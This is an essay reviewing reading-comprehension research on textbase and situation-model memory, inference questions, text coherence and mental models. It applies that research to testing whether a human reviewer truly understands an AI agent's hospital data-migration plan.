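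Using d' also assumes that familiarity follows a normal curve for both kinds of sentence, with the same spread. Suppose that false sentences have an average familiarity of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while true unstated sentences have an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.5. A reader who says yes to anything above 0.5 gets a d' of 0.83. A more cautious reader with the same memory, who says yes only above 1.5, gets 1.17. The scores differ only because the second reader is more cautious, and d' is meant to correct for that.

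Schmalhofer and Glavanov could have checked the spread by asking students how confident they were, but they collected only yes and no answers. There is some reason to expect unequal spreads, because inferences vary a great deal. Kintsch and colleagues give the example that Nick wore pants. A reader can be more confident that Nick wore pants than that he bought the newspaper he looked at, yet in their simulation the statement about pants would seem no more familiar than the false statement that he went swimming.

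The method assumes that each pair of versions differs in only one respect. The false LISP sentences differed from the true ones in more than truth, because the researchers also changed the item itself, for example from PSY100 to PSY.100. A student could have rejected the false sentence by remembering that PSY100 had no dot. The researchers tried to prevent this by choosing changes that are hard to notice.

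### One memory or three?

Even if all these assumptions hold, separate scores do not prove that the mind keeps separate representations.

Fletcher and Chrysler published a different test in 1990, and Frank and colleagues call its results compelling evidence for three levels. In one of the test's stories, George buys five art treasures at different prices. His wife is angry to learn that the necklace cost more than the carpet. Readers later saw that sentence without its last word and chose between two endings.

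When readers chose between "carpet" and "rug", only memory for the wording could help. When they chose between "carpet" and "painting", both endings were true, because the necklace cost more than either, but the story had stated only one. When they chose between "carpet" and "vase", the wrong ending was both unstated and false, because the vase cost more than the necklace. Readers did better than chance on the first choice, better still on the second and best on the third.

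Frank and colleagues then reproduced this pattern with a single representation. They trained a small neural network to read sentences about Bob and Jilly, the two characters in their miniature world, and to produce the situation that each sentence describes. Between input and output, the network encoded each sentence as one pattern of activity over six units. The researchers measured how far apart these patterns were, assuming that people more easily confuse sentences whose patterns are close together.

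The network's patterns were closest for sentences that differed only in word order, such as "Bob and Jilly play soccer" and "Jilly and Bob play soccer". They were further apart for "Bob play soccer" and "Jilly play soccer", which state different things but describe the same situation, since in this world the two always play soccer together. Sentences that described different situations were furthest apart. This shows that one representation can produce three steps in the scores, although the network's comprehension was too weak for it to be a good model of a competent reader.

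Schmalhofer and Glavanov considered a similar objection to their own results, that the levels differ in content but not in kind of memory. On this view, readers store a single network of propositions, and which ones they store depends on their goal. When a test sentence isn't in the network, they work out on the spot whether it is plausible.

They reply by pointing to the stated-content scores. All the test sentences were about specific examples of LISP data, which the programming group should have concentrated on. If those students had merely stored more propositions about the examples, they should have remembered the stated details better than the summary group did, but they remembered them worse.

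The argument is reasonable but depends on the second experiment. In the third, after the 15-minute interruption, the two groups showed no reliable difference in memory for stated content. When Schmalhofer and Glavanov analysed both experiments together, the effect of the reading goal on the pattern of scores was only marginally significant. They ask for research with other texts and readers to decide between the explanations.

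Kintsch and colleagues' account also does not require separate memory stores for wording, stated content and situation. In their view, the reader has one representation of "Nick", which counts as a word in a sentence, part of a proposition or a person going to the movies, depending on which of its connections one looks at. Kintsch and Rawson add that any test given after reading may measure what people reconstruct during the test as well as what they took in while reading.

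For someone testing reviewers, it matters when a reviewer draws an inference, and the number of memory stores makes little difference. A test sentence about copies may prompt a reviewer to work out for the first time that only one full copy exists after 02:00. They would pass the test, even though they hadn't realized this when they read the plan and might have approved it.

### Asking a separate question for each level

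The student who has memorised the manual scores zero for the situation because the test only asks whether sentences appeared in the text. Schroeder, Richter and Hoever (2008), in *Getting a picture that is both accurate and stable*, instead asked three questions about each sentence: whether the text stated the information, whether it matched the text's content so that a reader could at least infer it, and whether it was convincing. If the text implied a sentence but did not state it, the student can answer no to the first question and yes to the second.

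Seventy psychology students read two long texts, one about attraction between people and one about smoking. The researchers had rewritten 30 sentences in each text to contain an error of argument, such as circular reasoning or reversed cause and effect. The students then judged paraphrases, inferences and distractors (sentences on related topics that neither appeared in the text nor followed from it).

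To correct for guessing, Schroeder and colleagues used a multinomial model, which treats each answer as the outcome of a series of branching possibilities. A student may say "the text stated this" because they remember it that way, with probability t. Otherwise they may guess yes, with probability g:

P(yes) = t + (1 − t)g

The text never stated the distractors, so a yes to one of them counts as a guess. Students said yes to about 7% of them, so g is 0.07. They said yes to 65% of the paraphrases of well-argued sentences, which makes t (0.65 − 0.07) / (1 − 0.07), or 0.62. The model handles the second question the same way, but with separate probabilities for information the student remembers as stated and information the student does not.

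For paraphrases, t was about the same whether the original sentence was well argued (0.62) or badly argued (0.59). Answers to the second question depended much more on the quality of the argument. Among inferences that students did not remember as stated, the estimated probability of being in the situation model was 0.49 if the inference was well argued and 0.17 if it was badly argued. Because argument quality affected the answers to the two questions so differently, Schroeder and colleagues recommend separate questions for the textbase and the situation model.

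The first question did not measure only the textbase, however. For well-argued inferences t was 0.37, so students often remembered the text as stating something they had only inferred. Answers to the third question also showed an influence in the other direction, with students more likely to find information convincing once it was part of their situation model.

The second question, "Does this follow from the plan?", is the most useful for a reviewer who has the plan on the screen, because answering it still requires thinking about how the steps fit together.

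The method needs more work before it can score individual people. Schroeder and colleagues say the structure of the model would have to change first. When they fitted the existing model to each student separately, they had to reject it for 10 of the 70, even though every student had judged 180 sentences. A six-step plan doesn't contain enough material for a test that long.

Asking whether a sentence follows from the plan also gives the reviewer a lot of help. From the sentence "From 02:00 until the backup ends, only one full copy exists", the reviewer learns which part of the night to look at and what to count, and a reviewer who guesses will be right half the time. To come up with the sentence unprompted, the reviewer would have to think of counting the copies at each hour. Someone who correctly judges the sentence true might therefore never have thought of it before approving the plan.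 Similarly, the LISP students who had prepared for a programming task were tested only on judging sentences, so their scores don't show whether they could have written an expression.

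## Inference questions

A reviewer gets less help from a question they must answer in their own words than from a sentence they only have to judge true or false. But some questions require much more understanding than others. "How long does the backup take?" and "Why can't the wards edit during the replay?" both require an inference, but a reviewer could answer the first without understanding what the plan does to the hospital's data.

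### Four kinds of inference

*Automatic Generation of Inference Making Questions for Reading Comprehension Assessments* (Ma, Flor and Wang, 2025) classifies the questions in a reading test for grades 3 to 12 by the inference each one requires. The categories include resolving a reference, connecting two facts stated in the text, and filling a gap from general knowledge. For questions about plans, it helps to add a category for explaining a cause or purpose, although it overlaps with the others.

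| Kind of inference | Question about the records plan | Answer | What the reader usually needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolving a reference | How long does the backup take? | An hour, because "this" in step 6 means writing the backup | Textbase |
| Connecting stated facts | How long after the wards switch servers does the backup finish? | Two hours, from 01:30 to 03:30 | Textbase and some arithmetic |
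| Filling a gap from general knowledge | At 03:00, could the hospital restore its records from the old servers' disks? | No, because the backup is only half written | Situation model |
| Explaining a cause or purpose | Why can't the wards edit during the replay? | An edit made then could miss the replay and stay behind on the old servers | Situation model, unless the plan gives the reason |

Even simple textbase inferences, such as working out who a pronoun refers to, can take some knowledge. In an example from Kintsch and Rawson, Scott watches while Henry falls down some stairs, and then "he" runs for a doctor. Readers take "he" to be Scott because a man who has just fallen downstairs probably can't run. Every reader knows this, so a question about what a word refers to mostly checks that the reviewer has read the step correctly.

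Questions that require a reader to connect stated facts are harder to classify. Kintsch and Rawson describe a turtle sitting on a log and a fish swimming under it. Most readers picture the scene and see at once that the turtle is above the fish. Someone could also infer this from a rule about "above" and "under" without picturing anything. In the same way, a reviewer can subtract 01:30 from 03:30 without thinking about where the records are.

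A question is much harder to answer from a list of remembered steps if it doesn't tell the reader which facts to connect. The question about the two hours names both events, the switch and the end of the backup. The earlier question about how long the new servers hold the only full copy mentions neither the erasure nor the backup, so the reviewer has to realise that those are the events that matter.

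A question that requires general knowledge can also fail because the reader may be able to answer it without the text. Ma and colleagues' example of a good gap-filling question is based on a passage about how living organisms take carbon out of the atmosphere by photosynthesis. It asks which organisms play a crucial role in removing carbon dioxide, and the pupil has to know that plants photosynthesise. A pupil who knows this could probably pick "plants" from the four options without reading the passage. The question about 03:00 is safer because the reviewer also needs the plan's timetable.

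Readers often have to infer a cause along with other facts. Lien (2013), in *Text Coherence, Reading Ability, and Children's Scientific Understanding*, uses the example of a waitress who drops a cup, followed by the sentence "The girl's finger bled." The reader has to infer that the girl is the waitress and that the broken cup cut her. A reader might make only the first inference and so know who was bleeding but not why. A "why" question about a plan can detect this kind of partial understanding if the plan doesn't state the reason.

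### Writing questions from dependencies

A tester can find good inference questions by tracing the plan's dependencies. The tester starts by listing the steps and noting what each one needs and what it changes. Comparing these notes would show that step 6 depends on step 5, because step 5 frees the old servers' disks and step 6 needs the space.

The tester then compares every pair of steps in this way. A plan with n steps has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the records plan has 15. A plan with 20 steps has 190, so it would be sensible to compare only steps that use the same data or machines. Some dependencies involve three steps, but the tester usually finds them while comparing one of the pairs.

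Next, the tester marks the dependencies that the plan leaves unstated and writes a question about a consequence of each. A question about the dependency itself, such as "Does the backup depend on the erasure?", would show the reviewer what to look for. To answer "Could the erasure come after the backup?", the reviewer has to find the dependency first.

| Steps | Unstated dependency | Question | Answer |
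|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | The log has to start no later than the copying | Could the agent start the log at 22:30? | No. Earlier edits to records it had already copied would never reach the new servers. |
| 1, 2 and 3 | The replay carries over edits that the copying missed | The agent copies a record at 23:00 and a nurse changes it at 00:30. When does the change reach the new servers? | During the replay, between 01:00 and 01:30. |
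| 3 and 4 | The old copy receives no edits after the switch | At 01:45, could the wards go back to the old servers without losing any work? | Not if anyone has edited a record since 01:30. |
| 5 and 6 | The erasure frees the space that the backup needs | Could the erasure come after the backup? | No. The disks hold only one full copy. |

The wording needs to specify that the agent copies the record at 23:00, because otherwise the question about the nurse would have two possible answers. If the agent didn't reach that record until 00:45, the copy would already include the nurse's change.

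The question about the order of the erasure and the backup has a yes-or-no answer, so the tester should also ask for the reason. "No, because the wards might still be using the old copy" is the right answer for the wrong reason, since the wards moved at 01:30. "Yes, and it would be safer" is wrong, but it shows that the reviewer noticed the danger of erasing first and missed the limit on disk space.

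Two of these questions mention a change to the plan, but they aren't what-if questions, because the reader only has to say whether the plan's constraints allow the change, not what would happen as a result.

Whether a question requires an inference also depends on how the agent wrote the plan. Suppose step 5 had read: "02:00: erase the patient records on the old servers, because their disks have room for only one full copy and the backup needs that room." A reviewer could then answer the question about the order from memory. This wording is better for many readers, but research on how explicit a text should be suggests that some may get less out of it.

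### When a less explicit text helps

In 1996 Danielle McNamara, Eileen Kintsch, Nancy Butler Songer and Walter Kintsch published *Are Good Texts Always Better?*, which reports two experiments with schoolchildren reading about biology. In the first, each pupil read one of three versions of a text. More coherent writing, which spells out more of how its ideas fit together, helped them.

In the second experiment, pupils read one of four versions of a text, each combining high or low local coherence with high or low global coherence. Local coherence is the links between neighbouring sentences, and global coherence is the links between each part and the overall topic. According to *Assessing Text Representations With Recognition* (Long, Wilson and colleagues, 2006), McNamara's team raised local coherence by replacing pronouns with full noun phrases, adding explanations that tied new concepts to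 familiar ones, and using the same words for the same things. They raised global coherence by adding topic headings and sentences that related each paragraph to the subject of the text.

The pupils recalled the text and answered questions about what it stated, tasks that mainly test the textbase. They also answered inference questions, solved problems and sorted keywords, which all depend more on a situation model. According to Editing Research's *how less clarity could improve active processing* (2022), all the pupils recalled more from a coherent text. But on the inference questions, problems and sorting, pupils who already knew a lot about the topic did better after a less explicit version, while those who knew little did better after a more explicit one.

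The proposed explanation is that when a text doesn't say how two sentences are connected, knowledgeable readers have to work out the connection from what they already know, and doing so builds a situation model. Readers without that knowledge can't work it out.

### Scoring the sorting task

In the keyword sorting task, pupils arranged words from the topic into groups before and after reading the text. The score depends on how much closer their groups were to the text's organisation of the ideas after reading. Pupils sort twice because a knowledgeable pupil may group many of the words correctly from the start.

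A tester could use a simple version for the records plan, with six cards: edit log, replay, read-only wards, erasure, backup and disk space. One sensible arrangement puts the log, the replay and the read-only wards together, because they stop the hospital losing edits. The erasure, the backup and the disk space form the other group, because they all concern the old disks. Six cards make 15 pairs. In this arrangement, 6 pairs belong together and 9 do not. The reviewer's score could be:

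score = share of the 6 matching pairs put together − share of the other 9 pairs put together

Suppose that before reading, a reviewer groups the log with the backup as safeguards, the replay with the erasure as actions, and the read-only wards with the disk space as limits. None of these pairs belongs together, so the score is 0/6 − 3/9, or −0.33. After reading, the reviewer groups the log, the replay and the read-only wards, pairs the erasure with the disk space, and leaves the backup on its own. The score is now 4/6 − 0/9, or 0.67, a gain of 1.00.

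Both of the missing pairs involve the backup. The reviewer seems to understand how the plan protects the wards' edits and that the erasure frees space, but has not connected either the erasure or the space to the backup. A total score would not show this. The subtraction prevents a reviewer from scoring well by putting all the cards in one pile, since that gives 1 − 1 = 0.

The sorting task has two weaknesses as a test of whether a reviewer understands a plan. The tester decides which grouping is correct, so a reviewer who groups the log with the backup because both protect data could be marked wrong despite having a sensible reason. Sorting also doesn't test whether the reviewer knows the order of the steps. A reviewer who mistakenly believes the backup comes before the erasure would still put the two cards together and get full credit, even though that mistake could cause the hospital to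 lose its records.

### How far the effect holds

McNamara and Walter Kintsch published a related study, *Learning from Texts*, in the same year. Long and colleagues compare the two studies and find three patterns. In the study with Songer and Eileen Kintsch, knowledgeable readers did better with the less coherent text and other readers did worse. In *Learning from Texts*, knowledgeable readers again did better with the less coherent text, but coherence made no difference to the others. In both studies, some of the measures meant to reflect the situation model showed no effect of coherence.

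Long and colleagues then studied the question by testing memory. In their first experiment, 108 students read synopses of *Star Trek* episodes. Some versions explained who the characters were and what the technical terms meant, while others left more of this to the reader. For each sentence they recognised, the students reported whether they remembered details of reading it or just knew they had read it. Long and colleagues treat detailed recollection as a sign of a situation model and familiarity alone as a sign of a textbase. In a second experiment, which estimated the two kinds of memory by another method, the effect of coherence on recollection depended on the reader's knowledge, while familiarity showed no such pattern. This fits the theory, but it measures memory of sentences, not what the students could work out from them.

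Lien tested 91 sixth-graders on two science texts, one about diabetes and one about pain. On inference questions about one of the texts, weaker readers did better with the more coherent version. Stronger readers did no better or worse with it.

A much larger study, *Revisiting the Reverse Cohesion Effect* (McCarthy, Steinberg and colleagues, 2020), found little evidence of the original effect. The researchers, who included McNamara, gave 511 high school students a reading assessment on either ecosystems or women's suffrage and randomly assigned them either more explicit or less explicit texts.

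| Topic | Average score, less explicit texts | Average score, more explicit texts |
|---|---|---|
| Ecosystems | 45.3% | 46.1% |
| Women's suffrage | 34.4% | 33.9% |

The effect of explicitness did not depend on students' prior knowledge for either topic, but prior knowledge itself mattered a good deal. For the ecosystems texts, knowledge of science concepts predicted scores better than knowledge of isolated facts, and both predicted scores better than vocabulary did.

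McCarthy and colleagues suggest that they may have changed the wrong links. They made the texts more or less explicit as a whole, without checking whether each change affected anything the questions covered. The same could happen with a plan. If the agent explains at length why it starts a log but doesn't say why it erases the old copy at 02:00, the plan is more explicit overall, but the ninety-minute gap is just as hard to see.

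Reading skill also complicates the picture. Earlier work that McCarthy and colleagues cite indicates that readers who are both knowledgeable and strategic can learn more from the explicit text, perhaps because they look for connections without being forced to. Ozuru, Briner and colleagues (2010), in *Contributions of Self-Explanation to Comprehension of High- and Low-Cohesion Texts*, had readers explain a text to themselves as they read. The quality of those explanations was more closely related to comprehension when the text left out links between sentences. That relationship held after the researchers allowed for how much the readers already knew about the topic. So a gap may help only readers who stop to think about it.

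In *Generating Causal Relations in Scientific Texts*, Abel and Hänze (2019) gave 199 German high school students a science text. Some of the students read a version with visible blanks in place of causal connectives. At each blank, they chose between the German words for "because", "although", "therefore" and "however". A similar exercise for the records plan might be "The agent erases the old copy at 02:00, ___ the backup has not started". The right answer is "although", and choosing "because" would suggest that the reviewer has misunderstood the plan.

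Filling in the blanks did not raise the group's average on inference questions. On questions about stated content, the group did worse than the others at first but forgot less over the next two weeks. Students who filled the blanks correctly did better on both kinds of question than students who had read the complete text. This advantage remained after Abel and Hänze adjusted for differences in ability, but the successful students were not a random group, so the exercise may not have caused all of it. German grammar helped them choose the right words, because verb position can rule out two of the four options.

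### What this means for the writer of a plan

The studies give a plan writer reasons for and against spelling out every dependency. Doing so makes a plan easier to remember and helps reviewers who don't know much about servers, but it may leave an expert with little to work out, so that the expert reads passively. Abel and Hänze also point out that readers of a fully connected text may simply accept that one clause causes the other. If an agent wrote "erase the old copy, because the backup has replaced it", the sentence would read smoothly but be false, since the backup doesn't start until half an hour later.

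Leaving dependencies out on purpose would still be a poor way to keep an expert alert. The benefit is uncertain, and the hospital can't be sure that its reviewer is an expert. The stakes are also higher than the few marks lost by misunderstanding a textbook chapter, because a reviewer who fails to fill a gap in this plan may approve the loss of the archive.

A better way to make the reviewer think is to write a clear plan and ask questions about it. The agent can explain that the erasure has to come first because of the disk space, and the tester can still ask how long the hospital will have only one full copy. To answer, the reviewer has to combine the explanation with the timetable. Alternatively, the tester can show the reviewer a bare list of steps, ask the questions, and then reveal the agent's reasons.

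### Getting a machine to write the questions

If an agent produces several plans a day, nobody will have time to write questions for each one by hand. Ma and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, could write inference questions. They gave it ten short encyclopedia passages and asked for three kinds of multiple-choice question, which required the reader to link sentences through a pronoun, connect stated facts, or fill a gap from general knowledge. The instructions included worked examples from either four or six other passages, with or without written reasoning.

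Three specialists in reading tests judged 93.8% of the resulting 357 questions good enough for use in schools, meaning that the marked answer was correct, the other options were clearly wrong and the content suited the age group. But only 42.6% required the kind of inference the researchers had asked for.

The most successful instructions, with examples from six passages and no written reasoning, raised the figure to 46.1%. Results still varied widely by question type.

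| Kind of question requested | Share of questions that matched |
|---|---|
| Filling a gap from general knowledge | 60.0% |
| Using a pronoun to join sentences | 53.3% |
| Connecting stated facts | 24.1% |

With these instructions, 34.8% of the questions were factual and needed little or no inference. In one case, GPT-4o was asked for a question that connected facts and wrote "Where can people buy doughnuts?", although the passage stated that doughnuts are sold at doughnut shops, bakeries and grocery stores. This is a serious problem for anyone testing whether a reviewer understands a plan, because a reviewer with only a good textbase could answer a third of a test meant to measure inference. Asking the model for its reasoning didn't solve the problem, as the specialists found the reasoning adequate for only 37.2% of the questions that included it.

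People also find these categories difficult. When the three specialists first judged the kind of inference independently, each pair agreed on about 70% of the questions. Agreement rose to between 85% and 94% after each specialist reconsidered the cases where the other two disagreed with them. No pupils answered the questions, so the study can't show whether the questions that matched were better at separating pupils who understood a passage from pupils who only remembered it.

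GPT-4o is far behind the models of late 2026, so 42.6% is probably too low an estimate for them, but the newer research doesn't repeat the test. The closest study is *Cognitively Diverse Multiple-Choice Question Generation* (Tian, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), which compares two ways of using GPT-5 to write questions about stated content, inferences and main ideas. One uses a single prompt. The other divides the work among several components, which plan the questions, write each type separately and then check them. In tests with human readers, the questions from the divided process were harder and better at separating strong readers from weak ones. Experts also judged their wrong options more plausible, particularly for inference questions. Both methods used the same model, so the improvement came from the procedure.

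Two other studies used older or smaller models and rated questions on Bloom's taxonomy, which ranks mental tasks from lowest to highest: remembering, understanding, applying, analysing, evaluating and creating. Uçar, Aldabe and colleagues (2026), in *High-Order Question Generation in a Multilingual Educational Context*, asked GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 for 300 demanding questions about school physics in Basque, Spanish and English. Teachers considered about 77% of the questions answerable, and placed only half of those in the top three levels. Yet they would use 94% of the answerable questions in class, some of them after changes. As with GPT-4o, people who know the subject can be happy with a question that doesn't do what its writer intended. Wang, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *From Memorization to Creation*, analysed 20,700 questions from six models and found that more detailed prompts raised the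 share of higher-level questions from the small model InternLM3-8B-Instruct by 11.53%.

A question can rank high on Bloom's taxonomy without requiring a situation model. "Evaluate whether the records plan is safe" ranks near the top, but a reviewer could answer it with a few general remarks about the value of backups.

A tester can check machine-written questions with the list of dependencies. For each question, the model should list the steps that the reader has to combine. The tester then tries to answer the question from each step alone, with the others covered. If any single step is enough, the question doesn't test a dependency between steps. This check takes a few minutes for a six-step plan and would have caught the doughnut question.

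The tester should also list the dependencies without help from the agent that wrote the plan. That agent would presumably have fixed or mentioned the ninety-minute gap if it had noticed it, and it is unlikely to write a question about a gap it missed.

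## What-if and transfer questions

Inference questions are about the night as the agent planned it. A reviewer who answers them all may still not know what would happen if the night went differently. What-if questions test whether the reviewer knows this, and transfer questions test whether they can apply the plan's method to a new problem.

Both kinds of question are meant to require a situation model. For a what-if question, the reader starts from the changed condition and works out its effects step by step. For a transfer question, the reader has to know why the method works, because some of its parts will need replacing. But a reader who has memorised a suitable rule can sometimes answer either kind without a model of the plan.

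### Changing one condition of the records plan

Suppose that copying takes four and a half hours instead of three, and the agent carries out all the other steps at their planned times. The copying would now end at 02:30, half an hour after the agent erases the old copy. If the agent copies at a steady rate, it has copied 4/4.5 of the records by 02:00, or about 89%. The erasure destroys the other 11%, which the log of edits can't restore. For any copying time of T hours, where T is more than 4:

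share of records lost = 1 − 4/T

A reviewer who understands the plan would also notice that the trouble starts before 02:00. The wards move to the new servers at 01:30, when the agent has copied only 78% of the records. For the next half hour, a nurse could look up a patient and find nothing. The old servers still have every record during that time, so someone who realised why the patient was missing could stop the agent before the erasure.

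A reviewer who answers "everything finishes an hour and a half late" has treated the plan as a chain in which a delay pushes back every later step. Many plans work that way, but in this question the other times stay as scheduled.

A reader can also get the right answer by applying a familiar rule. People who run servers learn never to delete an original until the copy is finished. Someone who knows this rule can answer just by noticing that 02:00 is earlier than 02:30, without thinking about the wards, the log or the backup. The tester can guard against this by asking several what-if questions, including some where a familiar rule gives the wrong answer.

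| Changed condition | What happens | A plausible wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Copying takes 4 hours 30 minutes | The erasure destroys about 11% of the records | The move finishes late but safely |
| Copying takes 3 hours 45 minutes | The wards lack some records for 15 minutes, but the agent has copied everything before the erasure | The erasure destroys records, because the copying is late |
| The backup takes two hours | The hospital has only one full copy for 150 minutes instead of 90 | Nothing changes except the finishing time |
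| Nobody edits a record all night | The log and the replay turn out to be unnecessary, but the 90-minute gap remains | The plan is now safe |

The answer for 3 hours 45 minutes assumes that the replay skips edits to records that haven't arrived yet. This does no harm, because the agent later copies those records from the old servers with the edits already in them. A reviewer who raises this point without being asked probably understands the plan very well.

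The last question in the table is useful because the change it describes does not affect the main danger. Reviewers will answer it incorrectly if they assume that every what-if question describes a disaster, or that removing one difficulty makes the plan safe.

### Using the method for an airline

One transfer question is about an airline that wants to move its bookings to new servers. Passengers book at all hours, so the system can never go read-only. How could the airline use the hospital's method?

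The airline can still copy its bookings while keeping a log, but replaying the log is difficult because it never stops growing. The hospital's log stops growing when the wards become read-only.

One solution is to replay the log several times, with each later replay applying the bookings made during the one before. In the records plan, three hours of edits take 30 minutes to replay, so replaying is six times as fast as editing. If the airline has the same ratio, 30 minutes of new bookings accumulate during the first replay and take 5 minutes to apply. The next batch takes 50 seconds, and the one after that about 8 seconds. The new servers nearly catch up with the old ones but may never fully do so, because another booking can always arrive during the last replay.

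To close the remaining gap, the airline could send every new booking to both sets of servers from a fixed time, such as 01:00. The log then only has to cover the period before 01:00. But if a passenger changes seats at 00:50 and again at 01:10, the second change may reach the new servers before the replay applies the first. The replay would then overwrite the newer seat with the older one. To prevent this, the new servers need to compare the times of the two changes and keep the later one.

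A reviewer who suggests making the system read-only at four in the morning has copied the hospital's step without noticing that the airline rules it out. One who says "replay it again until there is almost nothing left, and send new bookings to both" has understood what the read-only period was for. But a database engineer might give that answer from experience, without reading the hospital's records plan. A good answer to a transfer question is therefore evidence of understanding the plan only if people who haven't read it usually can't give one.

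### Learning a device with and without a model

In *The Role of Prior Knowledge in Operating Equipment From Written Instructions*, the psychologist David Kieras (1985) describes readers who knew that a recall test was coming and could study for as long as they liked. They spent longer on the unfamiliar parts of a text and then recalled them as well as the familiar parts. Readers recalled the familiar parts better only when study time was limited or the test was a surprise. Kieras concluded that recall tests could hide large differences in what people know, so the later experiments in the project had people operate equipment instead.

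*The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device* (Kieras and Bovair, 1983) reports one such experiment, in which 40 people learned ten procedures for a control panel with a power switch, a selector, two buttons and four lights. The goal was to make one of the lights flash. Twenty people learned the procedures by rote. The other 20 first learned how the device supposedly worked, through a story based on *Star Trek* in which power flows from the ship to an energy booster, then to two accumulators that store it, and then from one of the accumulators to the ship's weapons. The selector determines which accumulator supplies the power. This group had to answer every question on a quiz about the system correctly before starting the procedures.

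Two procedures were for normal operation. The other eight were for malfunctions in which one or two components had failed, so they resemble what-if questions about a familiar device. Kieras and Bovair also included unnecessary steps in four of the procedures. For example, if the booster's light stays off when the power is on, the weapons can't fire, but people were taught to try firing anyway before reporting a fault. Someone who understood what the light meant could skip those steps.

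| Measure | With the model | By rote |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to learn one procedure | 194 seconds | 270 seconds |
| Correct procedures over three tests | 80% | 67% |
| Correct procedures after one week | 78% | 71% |
| Shortcuts taken after one week, where one existed | 48% | 16% |

The biggest difference was in shortcuts, which nobody had taught. The difference in how well people remembered the procedures a week later was much smaller. People took about 19 minutes to learn the model, but it saved them only about 13 minutes of training on the procedures.

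Kieras and Bovair then ran a second experiment in which ten people had to discover the procedures for themselves while thinking aloud. The five who had learned the model took an average of 7.4 actions to make the light flash on their first attempt, and the minimum for the method they chose was 7. Four of the five without the model first found a method that needs only 5 actions, but it took them an average of 26 actions to find it.

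They then faced eight malfunctions, and went through the whole set two or three times.

| | First run | Second run | Third run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average actions per malfunction, with the model | 9.2 | 8.4 | – |
| Average actions per malfunction, without the model | 23.1 | 10.7 | 8.2 |

By their third run, the people without the model needed no more actions than the people with it had needed on their second. They had improved by collecting rules, such as that the device won't work if the booster's light is off. They stated an average of five correct rules each, compared with 1.4 for the people with the model. They also came up with some wrong ones, such as that the device never works twice in a row.

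This is a clear case of rules taking the place of a model, and the number of actions on the third run would not have revealed it. People's comments were more informative. Those with the model explained a failure by naming the component that had no power. Those without it often called the device random, and three of the five suspected the experimenters of tricking them. So a tester should use what-if questions that are new to the reviewer, and should ask for the reasoning as well as the answer.

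Practice on similar questions has the same effect. Wolfe and Bowdle (2024), in *Textbase and situation model representations as educational constructs*, review studies in which students practised mathematics problems either grouped by type or mixed together. With grouped practice, students did well on the practised problems. Mixed practice was slower at first, but students did better on new problems and on tests a week or more later. Wolfe and Bowdle compare what students gain from grouped practice to a textbase, because it is a fragile kind of memorising. A reviewer who practises on ten questions about late copying may learn only that late copying is bad.

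### Which knowledge helped

The *Star Trek* account gave people an interesting story, some general principles, and the connections between the controls and the components. Kieras (1984), in *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, separated these kinds of information in an experiment with 30 people. Some learned which control acted on which power path, either with the story or with all traces of it removed. Others read a text of similar length about the physics of the imaginary weapons, which explained how matter and antimatter supply the energy but left out the controls. The rest learned nothing about how the device worked. Everyone then tried to operate the device in ten situations.

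| Average number of actions tried | Without the story | With the story |
|---|---|---|
| Not told which control acts on which path | 24.3 | 17.7 |
| Told which control acts on which path | 6.3 | 6.3 |

Knowing the connections made a large difference. The story and the physics made no reliable difference, but each group that didn't learn the connections had only five people, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

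Kieras also wrote a computer program that worked out how to operate the device from the diagram and some general rules about how power flows. Its predictions of how long people would pause before each action agreed with their actual pauses. This supports the idea that people used the connections to reason about what to do.

In the records plan, general knowledge of why hospitals keep backups corresponds to the weapons' physics, and knowing which disks each step reads, fills or clears corresponds to the connections. If the result carries over, a reviewer could explain data protection very well and still be unable to say what happens when the copying runs late. A reviewer also needn't know how a disk stores data. Kieras and Bovair argue that a model can be quite superficial and still be useful, as long as the person can use it to work out what to do. They say people need no model at all to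 use a telephone, because the procedure is simple and the same every time.

People can also draw wrong conclusions from a model. In the first experiment, 28% of the model group's errors were never pressing the firing button because they had wrongly concluded that the device couldn't work, compared with 5% of the rote group's errors. A reviewer who trusts their own model too much might similarly reject a sound plan without checking the step that makes it work.

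### Remembering a town and finding your way around it

The device experiments compared people who had been given a model with people who hadn't, but readers usually have to build their own. Kintsch's 1986 article *Learning From Text* had already distinguished remembering a text from learning from it, and an experiment from the previous year illustrates the difference well.

For *Propositional and situational representations of text*, Perrig and Kintsch (1985) wrote two descriptions of an invented town. One gave directions for driving through it, and the other described the same places using compass directions. In their first experiment, readers recalled the texts quite well but were poor at working out spatial relations that the text had not stated. In a second experiment with simpler texts, readers could infer these relations, especially when the question took the same form as the text they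 had read. Perrig and Kintsch concluded that recall depends on a textbase, while inferences require a situation model, which may be a mental map or a set of directions.

A plan takes the reader through the night one step at a time. To answer "Which disks hold a full copy at 02:15?", the reader needs to know the state of the disks at that moment. The results suggest that a reviewer who has learned only the sequence of steps could find such a question difficult.

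Taylor and Tversky (1992), in *Spatial Mental Models Derived from Survey and Route Descriptions*, attribute the problem partly to the texts. Perrig and Kintsch's descriptions were long and detailed, and performance was poor overall. Perrig and Kintsch had also written the compass version by replacing words like "left" in the driving directions with words like "north", without changing the order. This version was less coherent and left some places without a definite location. For example, readers of the driving directions learned exactly where to reach Main Street, but readers of the compass version learned only that it crossed the highway.

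Taylor and Tversky wrote new descriptions of four invented places, including a zoo and a small town called Etna. They ordered each version to suit it and checked that a separate group of readers could place every landmark on a sketch. In the driving version, the reader goes east along the River Highway, turns left onto Mountain Road and sees a gas station immediately on the left. A reader who has built a mental map can work out that the gas station is at the northwest corner of the junction.

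In all four experiments, people were faster and more accurate on statements taken word for word from the text than on inferences. But they did equally well on inferences whether or not the statements used the same kind of directions as their text. They also drew very accurate maps. People who had studied a map instead of a description did about as well on all the tasks.

Readers can turn a sequence into a map if the text is clear and complete. When a reviewer fails a question of this kind, the tester should first check whether the plan contains enough information to answer it. For example, a reviewer who misreads "the old copy" in step 5 will get every later question about the disks wrong.

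In a 1987 study, Suzanne Mannes and Walter Kintsch had students learn an outline of background facts and then read a text about industrial uses of microbes. For some students the outline followed the order of the text, and for others it gave the same facts in a different order. Students with the matching outline remembered the text better, but those with the mismatched outline were better at judging inferences and solving problems, apparently because they had to work out for themselves how the outline and the text fitted together.

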